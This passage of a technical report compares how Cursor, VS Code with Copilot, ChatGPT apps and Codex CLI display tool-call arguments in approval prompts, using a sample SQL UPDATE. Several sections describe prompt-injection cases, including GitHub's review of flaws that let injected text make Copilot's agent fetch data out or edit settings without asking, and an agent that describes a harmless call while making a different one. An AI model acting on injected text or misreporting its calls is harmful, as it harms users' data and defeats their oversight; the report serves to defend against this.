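| 3.15.6, 6 August | Fault still present | No statement about this version |
| 3.15.12, 7 August | Fixed | No statement about this version |

The builds from 3.11.19 to 3.15.6 were all on Cursor's default release track, so the fault reached ordinary users as well as people testing early versions. Several users argued that Cursor should treat it as a security problem. They were right, because most of what can go wrong with a call depends on its arguments, and a prompt that names only the tool doesn't show them. Staff passed the concern on to the development team, but Cursor shipped at least three more minor versions with the fault after first confirming it.

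There is less evidence for the fix than for the fault, only one user's celebratory post about 3.15.12, a build on the Nightly track, where Cursor releases changes early. The post doesn't describe the repaired prompt, so the arguments may have returned behind an arrow or in some other form. As of 26 August, no staff member had confirmed the fix in the thread or named the first default-track release that contained it.

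Later releases probably include the repair, since a fix in a nightly build normally reaches the default track. Cursor's list of changes to its run modes goes up to version 3.23, and Releasebot's *Cursor Release Notes* (2026) records further updates up to 6 November without version numbers. The November documentation describes the arrow, but this is weak evidence because it also did so while the arrow was missing. Users of a current version can check for the arrow on a harmless call before they connect a tool with write access.

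### Prompts with only the reviewer's text

In Auto-review, some users saw text in place of the arguments. One reported in the main thread that, after an upgrade to 3.11.x, the prompt for a blocked call to an MCP tool named `create-doc` contained only the text of the review. The user wanted to read the document before the agent created it, and perhaps ask for changes, but the prompt only described a document-creation operation with a side effect. A second user called the MCP call "almost a black box".

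These are user reports. Staff confirmed in their replies that approval prompts lacked MCP arguments, but did not discuss the review text separately. The post about the fix in 3.15.12 does not mention the review text either, so it is unclear whether Auto-review prompts now show the arguments alongside it.

The review text is a kind of summary text that explains why a call might need approval, rather than what the call will do. This can be useful, particularly if the classifier detects a risk that the user would miss, but it is a poor substitute for the arguments. For the sample UPDATE, a correct review might be a warning that the statement changes customer records in the database. The developer expects that change, so the warning would give no reason to refuse, with or without the WHERE condition.

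### Why asking the agent is not enough

While the arguments were missing, staff advised users to keep risky tools off Always Run, so that every call would stop at a prompt with a Skip button. They also suggested asking the agent to write the exact SQL, paths or other arguments in chat before it made the call. In a later reply, they also recommended restricting a server to read-only access where possible. Staff described all this as a stopgap.

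Asking the agent is better than nothing because it can expose a misunderstanding. If the agent writes out an UPDATE with no WHERE clause, the developer can catch it before the call. But the chat message, like any summary text from the model, may not match the call. If the message included the WHERE clause and the call omitted it, the prompt would still read "running execute_sql in supabase", and the developer would discover the difference after the database had changed.

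Two other forum threads describe arguments going missing before they reach a tool. According to a reply in *allMcpTool schema missing arguments field*, about version 2.6.19 of March 2026, the model sometimes left the arguments field empty when it called an MCP tool. In *[3.12.x] MCP tool arguments not forwarded to server*, a user of 3.12.30 reported that calls reached the server with every argument undefined, although the same setup worked in 3.11.25. An empty SQL call is unlikely to do damage, but a chat message about what the agent intended to send might not reveal either problem. Even a complete approval prompt might not reveal the second, if Cursor lost the arguments after displaying it.

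The check is weakest against prompt injection, because an agent following injected instructions could describe a harmless call and make a different one. Read-only access is better protection because it doesn't depend on the prompt or on the agent describing its calls accurately, but it would also block the legitimate UPDATE that the developer in the example wants to run. During the regression, the safest option was to ask the agent for the SQL, read it, and run it by hand in a database program.

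### Earlier faults in the approval prompt

Cursor's prompts had also omitted important information before the July regression. In September 2025, a user of version 1.6.27 reported in *Tool calls flash 'Call MCP Tool' before becoming the actual tool instance* that each call first appeared as a generic card. Its buttons to run, skip or allowlist the tool seemed to do nothing until the real card replaced it a few hundred milliseconds later. Staff never replied to the report.

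In October, a user of 1.7.52 described a version of the fault in *"MCP Tool" instead of the actual tool name*. The real name usually appeared after a delay, but sometimes never did. Staff thought it looked like a race condition, a timing fault, between drawing the card and loading the tool's name. The user then reported the same fault with other servers and models, which makes a problem in Cursor itself more likely.

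In *MCP Tool permission misses tool name*, which concerns Cursor 2.0.18, staff called the missing tool name a known issue and advised users to wait for it to appear before approving. Waiting helps when the name is late, but in some cases it never appears, which a delay alone does not explain.

By January 2026, the approval prompt could omit the tool's name. In *Missing Tool Name in Agent Approval Dialog (Playwright MCP & Browser Automation)*, a user of version 2.4.22 saw the heading "Executing browser tasks" and buttons to skip or run, with nothing between them. Staff confirmed that the dialog was missing both the tool's name and its parameters, and advised users to work out from the chat which tool was about to run. This was worse than the July fault, because users could not tell from the dialog that the agent had picked the wrong tool.

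Version 2.4 also had the opposite problem, in which users could not approve a request. In *MCP Tool Stuck on "Waiting for Approval..." with no Approve option*, a user reported seeing only a Cancel button. Staff confirmed there that the Approve and Deny buttons did not render, even though the approval process was running in the background.

A missing button is a safer fault than a call that runs unseen, because the call waits. Staff advised users to work around the fault by switching to "Auto-Run in Sandbox", which loses that advantage because it would run MCP commands in an isolated environment without prompts. Isolation can protect local files, but it would not reverse a change to a remote database that the tool was allowed to reach.

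Users continued to report similar problems, but staff did not confirm that the cause was the same. In *Missing approval buttons in Cursor IDE prevent command execution*, a user of version 2.6.14 reported in March 2026 that the approval buttons for shell commands were missing. In *No Approve dialog, though agent wait for the approval*, another user, on a 3.2 nightly build from April, described an agent that waited for approval without showing a dialog.

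Cursor could also ask too often. In *For every request to MCP Cursor asks me to confirm run*, a user of a 2.7 pre-release build kept getting prompts for a tool already on the allowlist. Staff confirmed that this was a known issue and suggested a mode that approved all MCP calls automatically. That mode is a bad choice for someone with a trusted Jira tool and a database tool that can write, because it removes the prompts for both.

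## What does VS Code with Copilot show?

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that runs in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Before the agent runs a terminal command, the approval prompt shows the exact command. Before it uses a tool from an MCP server, the user has to expand the prompt to see the arguments. In January 2026, users could correct those arguments before the call ran. By November, they could no longer do so in a standard Copilot session.

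The prompt depends on the harness, the component that runs the agent. VS Code offers four: Copilot, Local, Claude and Codex. Copilot is the standard choice in the November documentation, and Microsoft plans to remove the Local harness in February 2027. Unless stated otherwise, the descriptions below cover Copilot sessions in late 2026.

### What is in view for each type of call

The table draws on three pages of Microsoft's VS Code documentation. *Use tools with agents*, in its version of 18 November 2026, covers tools in general. *Manage approvals and permissions* is undated but announces the same removal of the Local harness. *Your first agent session* is also undated, and its names for the permission settings date from spring 2026.

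| Call | In view | What opens on expanding |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal command | The exact command | Not documented |
| MCP or extension tool | The tool's name, plus any title and message from an extension's author | The input parameters |
| File read or edit | The path | Not documented |
| Web fetch | The site | Not documented |

This is close to the AWS design guidance described earlier and has the same weakness, because SQL sent through an MCP tool is harder to see than SQL in a shell command.

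After a call runs, its details stay in the conversation, collapsed by default. The experimental setting `chat.agent.thinking.collapsedTools` changes how VS Code groups these entries. Like Cursor's "Detailed" setting, it applies to the conversation, so it probably won't expand the arguments in an approval prompt.

Copilot makes many file edits without showing a prompt. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that Copilot sessions may approve edits automatically, and advises users to configure sensitive-file approval if they want to confirm edits before they are applied. The agent can save its edits directly in the session's folder, and the user then inspects the diff before committing. Claude Code's Manual mode prompts the user before most edits. It is unclear whether VS Code's sensitive-file prompt includes a diff. If it shows only the path, the user can refuse an edit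 to a file that shouldn't change, but can't judge the edit itself.

GitHub (2025) announced sensitive-file confirmation for version 1.104 on 12 September 2025. In that first version, agent mode asked for confirmation before it changed certain files. A developer who relies on that prompt should make a harmless edit to check that it still appears.

The Local harness requires two separate approvals for web addresses. The user first decides whether the agent may contact the address, which matters because an address can carry private data to the site. The user then decides whether the fetched text may enter the conversation. This is a good design because a page with an ordinary address can contain injected instructions, which the user can catch only by reading the text. Still, few people will read a long page closely before approving it. The documentation describes the two prompts only for Local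 sessions, so users of the Copilot harness may get just the first.

VS Code can also ask for approval after other tools have run, before their results enter the conversation. In Supabase's support-ticket example, a developer could notice the injected instructions at that point.

### How an extension's author writes part of the prompt

Extensions, the add-ons that users install in VS Code, can offer their own tools to the agent. VS Code's *Language Model Tool API*, the guide for people who write such extensions, explains how these authors can supply the main text of the prompt:

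1. The model chooses the tool and generates its input parameters.
2. VS Code passes the parameters to a function in the extension called `prepareInvocation`.
3. The function can return a title and a message for the prompt. If it returns nothing, VS Code uses a generic confirmation message.
4. If the user approves the call, VS Code runs the tool's `invoke` function with the parameters.

An author can't remove the confirmation dialog, although a user can choose to always allow the tool. The title and message are summary text by the tool's supplier. Because the function receives the parameters, the author can insert them into the message, but doesn't have to. For an imaginary extension with the same arguments as Supabase's `execute_sql`, the author might write:

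```ts
const confirmationMessages = {
  title: 'Run SQL',
  message: `Run a statement in ${options.input.project_id}?`
};
```

For the sample UPDATE, this would produce the question "Run a statement in shop-test?", which identifies the database but not what will change. The message may contain Markdown (plain text with marks for formatting), so the author could add `options.input.query` in a code block to show the SQL without a click. Microsoft only asks authors to give users enough context to understand what the tool is doing, so two database extensions can follow the guide and produce very different prompts.

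The guide's example tool counts the open tabs in a group of editor windows, and the message includes the group's number if the model supplies one. If the model doesn't, the tool counts the tabs in the active group, but the message leaves this out. The omission is harmless when counting tabs, but in a tool that deletes records from a default database, it would hide which database the call affects.

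The raw arguments reach the prompt separately from this text. Eclipse Theia's *Interface LanguageModelToolConfirmationMessages*, another editor's copy of the relevant VS Code definition, lists only two fields, `title` and `message`, and neither is reserved for arguments. The client therefore presumably takes the values behind the chevron (the small arrow beside the tool's name) directly from the call, which makes them better evidence than the author's message. This is a reason to expand the details even if the message looks complete, particularly for an unfamiliar extension.

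These definitions establish what an author can write, but not where the dialog places the arguments or which warnings the client adds. The best documented warning is a security disclaimer on web fetches, which dates from the fixes described below. For other tools, the code that draws the dialog determines the placement and warnings. That code could change quickly. GitHub (2026) reported on 8 April that VS Code had moved to weekly stable releases.

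MCP servers don't use `prepareInvocation`, which is part of the extension API. Their prompts probably show the tool's name and the generic text, with the details underneath. Formatted text in a prompt can also cause problems, as a later report about Markdown rendering in Copilot Chat shows.

### The move from editable to read-only prompts

In March 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that users could edit a suggested terminal command before running it. By January 2026, they could edit the input to tools in general. According to VS Code's *Use tools in chat*, the user clicked the chevron beside the tool's name, changed any of the input parameters and chose Allow to run the tool with the new values. The page did not distinguish between harnesses.

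The 18 November 2026 version of the page calls generic and terminal confirmations "read-only". If a call needs different parameters, the user has to reject it and tell the agent what to change. The page makes an exception for the Local harness and for tools from extensions, whose prompts can have editable fields.

That wording left it unclear which harness the general rule applied to. Five days later, the 23 November version of VS Code's *Use tools with agents* clarified that users can't edit the parameters in generic or terminal confirmations in Copilot sessions. The exception for Local and extension tools now appears in a part of the page about compatibility with the Local harness. It is still unclear whether an extension's tool can have an editable prompt in a Copilot session, though that placement suggests users shouldn't count on it.

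The change therefore happened between January and November 2026, but the documentation gives no exact date or reason. Most likely, Microsoft moved users to a different harness that never had the edit fields, rather than removing the fields from the old prompt. The Local harness still supports editing, and the built-in Copilot tools run in a separate component, the Copilot runtime, instead of in the editor. If that is what happened, many people will finally lose the feature in February 2027, when the Local harness and its editable prompts disappear.

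One advantage of read-only prompts is that the call the model requested is the call that runs, so the conversation matches what happened. When a user edits a call, the client has to tell the model, as Claude Code does for file edits. VS Code's January instructions don't mention such a notice.

A read-only prompt is a greater disadvantage for users who can see exactly what is wrong. They could type a missing line into an SQL statement in a few seconds without changing the rest. Instead, they have to explain the mistake, wait for the model to write a new call, and reread all of it in case the model changed something else. Users in a hurry may be tempted to approve a call that is almost right and fix the result afterwards.

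### What a wider approval covers

The buttons have changed along with the prompt. Theia's copy of the definition mentions "Continue" and "Cancel", the January 2026 page has "Allow" and "Skip", and the November pages have "Allow Once" and "Skip". A menu next to the approval button offers wider permissions.

In the guide to first sessions, the menu for terminal commands combines two choices. The user picks which commands to cover (all those with a certain beginning, one exact command, or every command) and for how long (this session, this workspace or always). The later documentation for Copilot sessions ties most approvals to what the prompt displays:

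| Call | What the wider approval covers |
|---|---|
| Terminal command | The exact command, or every command with a suggested beginning such as `npm run build` |
| Web fetch | Only the host in the prompt; approval for `https://example.com` leaves out its subdomains and the unencrypted `http://` version |
| File read or edit | One file or, if the prompt offers it, a folder; reading and editing need separate approvals |
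| MCP tool | Probably the tool with any arguments; a separate settings screen can also approve a whole server |

VS Code applies the folder option to the nearest parent Git repository, or to the file's own folder if there is no repository. So a developer who is asked about one file in a `config` folder and approves the folder has usually approved the whole project.

Web approvals are narrower than Claude Code's, which cover a domain, but they still apply to every page on the host.

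An approval in a Copilot session can last for that session or for all future sessions on the same machine. On the user's own computer, "Always Allow" for a terminal command also updates the user's VS Code settings. The Local harness can also limit an approval to one workspace, an option the documentation doesn't list for Copilot. That option is useful because permission to run a deployment script might be reasonable in one project and dangerous in another. A user who switches to Copilot apparently loses it and has to either approve the script again in each session or approve it everywhere.

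Remote sessions keep their own approvals, so "Always Allow" on a remote machine has no effect on the local one.

None of these options lets a user approve an MCP tool with one particular set of arguments. Microsoft has proposed something similar for extensions, in an API declaration file linked to issue 302393 in the VS Code repository. The addition would let an extension's author add a button that approves one combination of tool and arguments, with a label such as "Allow reading 'foo.txt'". This would be a clear improvement over approving the tool for all arguments, provided that the label is accurate. The user would see the author's description of the combination and would have to check the arguments separately.

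Users can stop the prompt from offering automatic approval for particularly risky tools by setting those tools to `false` in `chat.tools.eligibleForAutoApproval`.

### When no prompt appears

Since the spring of 2026, each session has had a permission level. The original three levels were Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. In the late 2026 documentation, the levels for Copilot sessions are Manual permissions (the default), Assisted permissions and Allow all. Autopilot has become a separate mode that also approves every tool call.

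With VS Code's Assisted permissions, a language model assesses each call, and the user sees a prompt only for calls it doesn't approve. Cursor's Auto-review is similar, but its agent can look for another approach before asking the user, so the user may never see a blocked call. VS Code's documentation doesn't describe such a step, so its users should see more of the calls the model doesn't approve. In both products, the user sees no prompt if the model wrongly approves a call.

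Some sessions never show an approval prompt. In the Agents window, VS Code's separate view for managing agents, a session can work in its own worktree, and sessions that do so always use Allow all. The worktree is a separate copy of the project, so it protects the project's files but not a remote database. A developer who moves a task into a worktree to be careful may therefore remove the prompt for the task's riskiest call.

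Slash commands can also turn off approval prompts, and their scope has changed. According to VS Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026), `/autoApprove` and its alias `/yolo` turned on automatic approval globally. The later documentation limits them to the current session, which is safer, and leaves global approval to a setting. Anyone who used either command in February may want to check that the global setting is off.

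The January 2026 page showed a terminal rule that set the delete command `del` to `false`, with a comment that described this as blocking the command. According to the later page, such a rule requires approval but doesn't block the command. In Copilot sessions, some commands run without a prompt because the Copilot runtime can approve commands that only read data or that run in a sandbox before VS Code checks the rules. Microsoft describes automatic approval of terminal commands as a convenience, because VS Code can miss parts of a complicated command.

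The other two harnesses have their own settings:

- Claude sessions can apply edits automatically, ask before applying them, or only write a plan.
- Codex sessions by default edit files in the workspace and run routine commands without asking. They ask before they use the internet or reach outside the workspace. Two other settings send approval requests to an automatic reviewer or give the agent full access.

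The documentation doesn't describe what these harnesses' prompts display, so a screenshot of an approval prompt in VS Code is hard to interpret without knowing the harness and the version.

### Confirmations that followed GitHub's security review

In 2025, a GitHub security researcher looked for ways to make Copilot's agent take harmful actions without asking the user. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes three flaws that each let instructions injected into outside text make the agent act before the user could refuse.

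| Fault | What happened | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty check of trusted web addresses | The fetch tool could send data to an untrusted site without a prompt | The tool asks before it fetches a new address and adds a security disclaimer |
| No confirmation in the Simple Browser tool | The tool could open an outside site, with data in the address, without a prompt | The user has to confirm before it opens a new address |
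| File edits took effect before review | A changed settings file could start a program before the user chose to keep or undo the edit | VS Code stopped edits outside the workspace, then added confirmation for sensitive files |

The third fault is the most instructive for judging a display because this one was accurate but came too late. VS Code showed the edits clearly, with buttons to keep or undo them, but the agent had already saved the files. "Keep" therefore did nothing, and VS Code reloaded some settings as soon as they changed. Outside researchers Johann Rehberger and Markus Vervier reported the same underlying problem.

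The fixes added prompts where there had been none. They aren't evidence that the existing prompts displayed too little, and the review didn't test whether users would notice a suspicious address or path. When GitHub published the review, the confirmation for sensitive files was available only in VS Code's preview edition. It reached the stable edition with version 1.104.

One of the fixes may no longer work as GitHub described it. GitHub separated the fetch tool from VS Code's list of trusted domains, which served a different purpose, so that any new address would bring up a prompt. According to the late 2026 documentation for Local sessions, the agent can again contact a trusted domain without asking, though the user still reviews the response. A Local user therefore can't expect a prompt for every new address. This doesn't mean the original fault is back, because that came from how VS Code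 compared addresses with the list.

### The sample UPDATE in VS Code

Suppose the agent calls `execute_sql` through Supabase's MCP server and leaves out the WHERE condition. The confirmation prompt should identify the tool, but the developer has to expand the details to see `query` and `project_id`. The developer may be able to add the missing condition there, depending on the date and the harness.

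| Session | Does a prompt appear? | Can the developer add the condition in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code, January 2026 | Yes, unless a saved approval covers the tool | Yes, in the expanded details |
| Copilot, Manual permissions, November 2026 | Yes, unless a saved approval covers the tool | No |
| Copilot, Assisted permissions, November 2026 | Only if the assessing model doesn't approve the call | No |
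| Copilot, Allow all, November 2026 | No | No |
| Local, default approvals, November 2026 | Yes, unless a saved approval covers the tool | Only if the fields are editable |

In a Copilot session with Manual permissions, the developer should choose Skip and tell the agent to update only customers who have not logged in since the start of 2024. The new call brings up another prompt, which the developer also has to expand. Approving the tool for the whole session at that point would also approve any later SQL.

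The developer can make sure the prompt appears by setting the tool to `false` in `chat.tools.eligibleForAutoApproval` and staying with Manual permissions. Microsoft says a tool set to `false` always requires manual approval, but it also says Allow all runs every call without confirmation, and it doesn't explain which takes priority.

If the agent runs the UPDATE through `psql` instead, the user can see the statement but has to choose more carefully from the approval menu. Approving the exact command covers only this statement, while approving every command that begins with `psql` would also cover any statement the agent sends that way later.

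## What does ChatGPT show when a connected app wants to act?

ChatGPT can send emails, change records and edit files in outside services. Developers who connect a tool in developer mode can click an arrow to see the full JSON of each call. For published apps, such as the one for Gmail, ChatGPT shows a card that describes the action and asks for approval. A tester of the Gmail app could open the exact email from the approval prompt, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much of a call the card shows for other apps.

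### Connectors, apps and plugins

OpenAI has renamed these connections more than once, so older descriptions can be hard to match with current screens. A December 2025 help article was titled *Developer mode and full MCP connectors in ChatGPT beta*, but its text used both "app" and "connector". In October 2026, OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* defined an app as a connection to an outside service. A plugin is a package that can contain apps, skills (instructions for a particular kind of task) or both. Users install the plugin, but the app inside it makes the calls that may need approval.

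ChatGPT's developer mode launched in September 2025, and Hacker News users discussed the launch on 10 September (thread copied on frontpage). Before then, ChatGPT's built-in tools could mostly only read or fetch data (InfoQ, 2025). The new mode let developers connect MCP servers whose tools can also write, for example to update a Jira ticket or a database. OpenAI described the mode as "powerful but dangerous".

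By late October 2026, business customers could add their own MCP server from the Plugins page without turning on developer mode. They must instead acknowledge a risk warning for each server, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*. OpenAI describes the JSON view only in its guide to developer mode, so it is unclear whether customers who add a server without that mode also see it. It is also unclear who can use tools that write, because the guide lists Plus and Pro accounts as eligible for full read and write access, while the October help page limits Pro users' custom servers to reading.

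### The payload before and after the call

In the September 2026 version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, each tool call has an arrow that opens and closes its details, including the full JSON input and output. Write actions need confirmation by default. OpenAI tells users to review the input that "will be sent" for a write action, because a wrong action can destroy, alter or share data.

These instructions concern two different moments. A view that contains both input and output must belong to a finished call, because a tool has no output until it has run. The advice about write actions only makes sense if the user can open the input before answering the prompt. OpenAI doesn't say that the same arrow is available then, but that is the natural reading. A user's report in *MCP Annotations Being Ignored* supports this reading, describing prompts to allow or deny a call and a "write" badge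 in the details.

Readers have interpreted the guide differently. VentureBeat's *OpenAI adds powerful but dangerous support for MCP in ChatGPT dev mode* says developers can inspect the inputs and "expected outputs" before a write runs. ChatGPT can't show the actual output before then, and OpenAI doesn't mention predicted outputs. A Hacker News commenter thought users had to approve the tool's responses, which would be too late to stop a write.

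Reading the JSON afterwards is enough to find out what went wrong with a harmless query, but after a write, the change has already happened, as during Cursor's July regression. A screenshot of ChatGPT's JSON is therefore evidence about the approval prompt only if the buttons to allow or deny the call are still visible.

### Which calls count as writes

ChatGPT uses the `readOnlyHint` annotation to separate reads from writes. If a tool lacks the hint, ChatGPT treats every call to it as a write. In Taylor's *Quick Fix*, a developer reports that ChatGPT listed all the tools on his server as write tools until he added annotations, even though they only fetched data.

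This default is sensible because a developer who forgets the hint causes extra prompts rather than missing ones. But if a tool that writes data is falsely marked read-only, ChatGPT doesn't ask for confirmation by default, so the user may first see the arguments after the call has run. OpenAI's *Reference* for developers (November 2026 version) understates this by saying that the hints "only influence" how ChatGPT frames a call to the user. Elsewhere in its developer documentation, OpenAI acknowledges that the hints help ChatGPT choose when to ask for confirmation.

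OpenAI also asks developers to set `destructiveHint` on tools that may delete or overwrite data, so that ChatGPT gets explicit approval before using them. In developer mode, the hint should make little difference by default, since ChatGPT already asks before any write. It probably matters more for users who have allowed some actions to run without a prompt.

Users reported the opposite problem in *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*. One had set `readOnlyHint` to true, but ChatGPT still asked for permission each time and marked the calls with a "write" badge. A second user confirmed the behaviour. The badge appears to be an exception to the MCP project's finding that clients didn't display annotations in approval prompts.

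In company workspaces, after an administrator approves a custom server, ChatGPT keeps a snapshot of the server's tools and their inputs, and doesn't apply later changes until an administrator reviews them. OpenAI doesn't say whether the snapshot includes annotations. If it does, a server couldn't relabel a write tool as read-only without that review. In developer mode, users refresh the tools themselves, so it makes sense to recheck the labels after each refresh.

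A developer-mode user can also have ChatGPT remember a choice to approve or deny a tool. The choice applies to that tool for the rest of the conversation, whatever arguments the model sends. ChatGPT prompts the user again in a new conversation or after a page refresh, whereas Claude Code and Cursor offer permanent approvals.

### The approval card for published apps

Ordinary users of published apps see a less technical prompt. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, updated in late August 2026, describes it as an "approval card describing the app and the proposed action". OpenAI advises users to check the app, the account and the action before approving. The article doesn't list the card's fields or state that they include the raw arguments.

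The best evidence of what the card contains comes from two journalists who tried sending email. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the card showed a collapsed view, and the tester clicked "Details" to review the exact email before clicking "Allow". The card may have changed since then, because the article directs readers to the Apps menu in Settings, which is now called Plugins in many accounts.

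iGeeksBlog's *I tried ChatGPT's new send email feature* describes a dialog that showed exactly what ChatGPT planned to send, but doesn't mention a click. The layout may have been different, or the tester may have left out that step. Users can usually also press a Send button above the draft in the conversation. This works well for email because users can read the draft laid out as a message and ask for changes before any prompt appears.

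An email is an easy case because its arguments are mostly text that anyone can read. Neither test establishes whether the details contain JSON or selected fields in a tidier layout, or whether ChatGPT treats other apps the same way.

OpenAI doesn't say who writes the description on the card. Its *Reference* lists the ChatGPT-specific fields that a developer can attach to a tool, and none of them is for approval text. Two fields hold status messages of up to 64 characters, which ChatGPT shows while the tool runs and after it finishes. The description probably comes from ChatGPT, either from fixed text in the client or from the model, though it may draw on the name the developer gave the tool. In VS Code, an extension's author can write the title and message of the approval prompt.

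Some apps also draw their own interface inside the conversation, which OpenAI calls a widget. If a call needs approval, ChatGPT withholds its arguments from the widget until the user agrees. So an app that deletes zones from a map can't use those arguments to highlight the chosen zone before the user approves, though that preview would be helpful. The restriction still seems right, because the app's supplier draws the widget and could make a dangerous call look harmless. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) warns administrators about such misleading widgets.

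Most of the complaints on OpenAI's forum are about how often ChatGPT asks for approval. In *Feature Request*, a user who had to confirm every MCP call, including Supabase queries, asked for a way to always allow a connector. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, another user wanted fewer prompts for routine updates in the note-taking service Notion, which they said they approved every time.

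The clearest complaint about missing detail appears in *This warning will scare some users*, which is older and concerns custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users configure for a particular purpose). A user found it unclear what an action did and asked for a label to explain it. Today's card describes the proposed action, which meets at least part of that request.

### Permission settings

An app's permission setting determines whether users see a card. The table gives the settings' names and rules from OpenAI's August 2026 help page.

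| Setting | Before ChatGPT reads data | Before ChatGPT changes something |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Does not ask | Asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | Does not ask if the action is low-risk | Does not ask if the action is low-risk; may ask or refuse otherwise |
| Allow all actions | Does not ask | Does not ask before supported actions |

"Allow low-risk actions" applies when no account, workspace, app or connection policy overrides it, so it appears to be the default. OpenAI says actions such as sending a message, editing a record, making a purchase and changing who can access a file may need more review. It doesn't publish a precise rule, so users can't easily predict whether a particular change will bring up a card.

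The standard menus for a whole account or workspace don't offer "Allow all actions", though individual apps may. A user can choose different settings for two accounts on the same service, for example to have ChatGPT ask for permission more often with a work mailbox than with a private one.

The card can offer wider approvals. "Allow low-risk actions" approves the current call and later low-risk ones through the same connected account. "Always allow" covers supported future actions, but only for some personal accounts. Members of company workspaces can't make that choice permanent.

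OpenAI has become less definite about when ChatGPT asks for confirmation. In its December 2025 help article, OpenAI promised "explicit confirmation modals" before writes. In its June 2026 whitepaper, it stated that external writes require confirmation, but two pages later said that administrators could limit prompts to important or sensitive actions. By October 2026, it said only that ChatGPT "may ask", depending on the app's permissions, the action's context and its potential impact. The October wording is the safer guide because it is newer and matches the settings users have.

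ChatGPT may also refuse a sensitive action without showing a card. In *Write actions blocked on custom MCP server* (Tade95), a Business customer found that write calls never reached the server. A reply in the thread pointed to the rules on permissions, context and impact. Such a refusal keeps the user's data safe, but the user can't see or correct the call.

### Phones, voice and workspace agents

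On Android, some users could not see the confirmation. In *Android app — Google Calendar integration appears frozen because confirmation popup is invisible*, edzaso reported that the app seemed to hang while creating a calendar event. On a desktop computer, edzaso found that ChatGPT was waiting for an answer to a "Confirm / Deny" prompt. OpenAI replied that the problem was already with its engineers.

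*Android ChatGPT blocks Apps SDK widget app destructive tool before MCP* (2803MEDIA, 2026) described a related fault in May. The developer's custom app had a tool for deleting map zones. The tool's confirmation appeared on the web and on iPhones, but not in version 1.2026.125 of the Android app, and the server's log had no record of the call. The Dropbox app did show its confirmation on the same Android phone. OpenAI's representative thought the Android client probably failed before it sent the call, and passed the case to a specialist team. The representative also advised the developer to keep the tool's destructive label rather than remove it to avoid the broken prompt.

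In both reports, the call waited or failed, so no unseen action took place. The reports don't show whether a working card on a phone contains as much detail as one on the web.

In voice conversations, users review requests with on-screen controls, which matters for long arguments that few people could check by ear. If ChatGPT starts a task in response to an event, such as a new email, and needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews the request.

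Workspace agents, which companies build for repeated tasks, have separate settings. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, as of June 2026 they ask before every write by default. The person who builds the agent can change this to "Never ask" or set rules for particular actions, so a colleague who uses the agent may see no card. Agents can also act through a shared account, and must do so in Slack. The account then matters as much as the arguments, because an email could go out under another person's name. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agent's approval prompt names the account.

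### The sample UPDATE in ChatGPT

Suppose the developer from the earlier example connects Supabase's server in developer mode, and the model leaves the WHERE condition out of its `execute_sql` call. ChatGPT should ask before running the call unless the server marks the tool as read-only. The developer can open the input, which contains `project_id` and `query`. The documented choices are to approve or deny, so the developer has to deny the call and ask for a corrected one.

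If a published app offered the same tool to ordinary users, the card would describe something like a database update, but we can only guess from the Gmail test whether its details would include the SQL.

| Situation | Does ChatGPT ask first? | Can the user read the SQL first? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer mode, default | Yes | Yes, after opening the details |
| Developer mode, earlier approval remembered | No | No |
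| Developer mode, tool wrongly marked read-only | Probably not | Probably not |
| Published app, Always ask | Yes, unless ChatGPT blocks the call | Perhaps, behind "Details" |
| Published app, Allow low-risk actions | Only if ChatGPT considers the call risky and doesn't block it | Perhaps, if a card appears |
| Published app, Allow all actions | No | No |

A developer can check every statement by using developer mode, opening the details each time and never letting ChatGPT remember an approval for `execute_sql`. In an Enterprise workspace, an administrator can also restrict the values that ChatGPT sends to a tool. A rule that accepts only `shop-test` as the `project_id` would stop the UPDATE from reaching the live shop even if nobody read the card, but it would not catch the missing WHERE condition.

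## What do Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Cline show?

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, shows a shell command in full before running it. For MCP tools, its prompt in February 2026 showed only the server and tool names, without the arguments, and a later version of the code added only a few of the arguments. Cline, an open-source agent that works inside VS Code, shows the arguments of MCP calls, according to a supplier of tools for it. There is less evidence about Google's Gemini CLI, but its documented design is to show a tool's details and arguments before the tool edits files or runs commands.

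The source code of all three clients is public. Individual changes to Codex's code include the on-screen text that automated tests expect, so the prompt's wording is unusually well documented. OpenAI numbers these changes in order, so undated ones can be roughly dated. Most of the changes described below date from July 2025 to about March 2026. Codex had reached version 0.169.1 by 18 November, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), so the current wording may be different.

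### Shell commands and file patches in Codex

Codex shows its approval panel at the bottom of the terminal, drawn by the code in `approval_overlay.rs`. OpenOxide's *Approval Flow*, a third-party guide to several agents' approval code, describes what the panel contains. The guide covers the network connection prompts added in *feat(tui): render structured network approval prompts in approval overlay (#11674)*, so it describes the code as of about February 2026 or later.

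For a shell command, the panel displays the command after a `$` sign, with coloured syntax, and prompts the user to confirm that they want to run it. If the request includes a reason, the panel shows it in italics above the command. It isn't clear whether the model or Codex writes this reason, so users should treat it like any other summary text.

Codex CLI also shows multi-line scripts in full. A test in *fix: truncate long approval prefixes when rendering (#8734)*, a change made between July 2025 and February 2026, uses a three-line Python script, and all three lines appear in the approval prompt. The user can choose "Yes, proceed" or "No, and tell Codex what to do differently". The documented options don't include editing the command.

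For some commands, Codex also offers to save a permanent rule so that it stops asking about commands that start with the same words. It leaves this option out if those words would take up more than one line, which is why the Python script has only two options. Claude Code has a similar restriction.

After the user decides, Codex adds an entry to the transcript, such as "You approved codex to run …". In tests from September 2025, Codex shortens the command in this entry if it is very long or has several lines. A user who scrolls back to check what they approved may therefore see only the beginning of the command.

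A file patch (a set of changes to one or more files) appears as a summary with each file's path and the number of changes. Ctrl+A opens the request full-screen, which OpenOxide recommends for long diffs. It is less clear how much of the changed text the user sees before pressing Ctrl+A. A patch request can also include write access to a whole folder, but OpenOxide's description of the panel doesn't mention a line for the folder's name.

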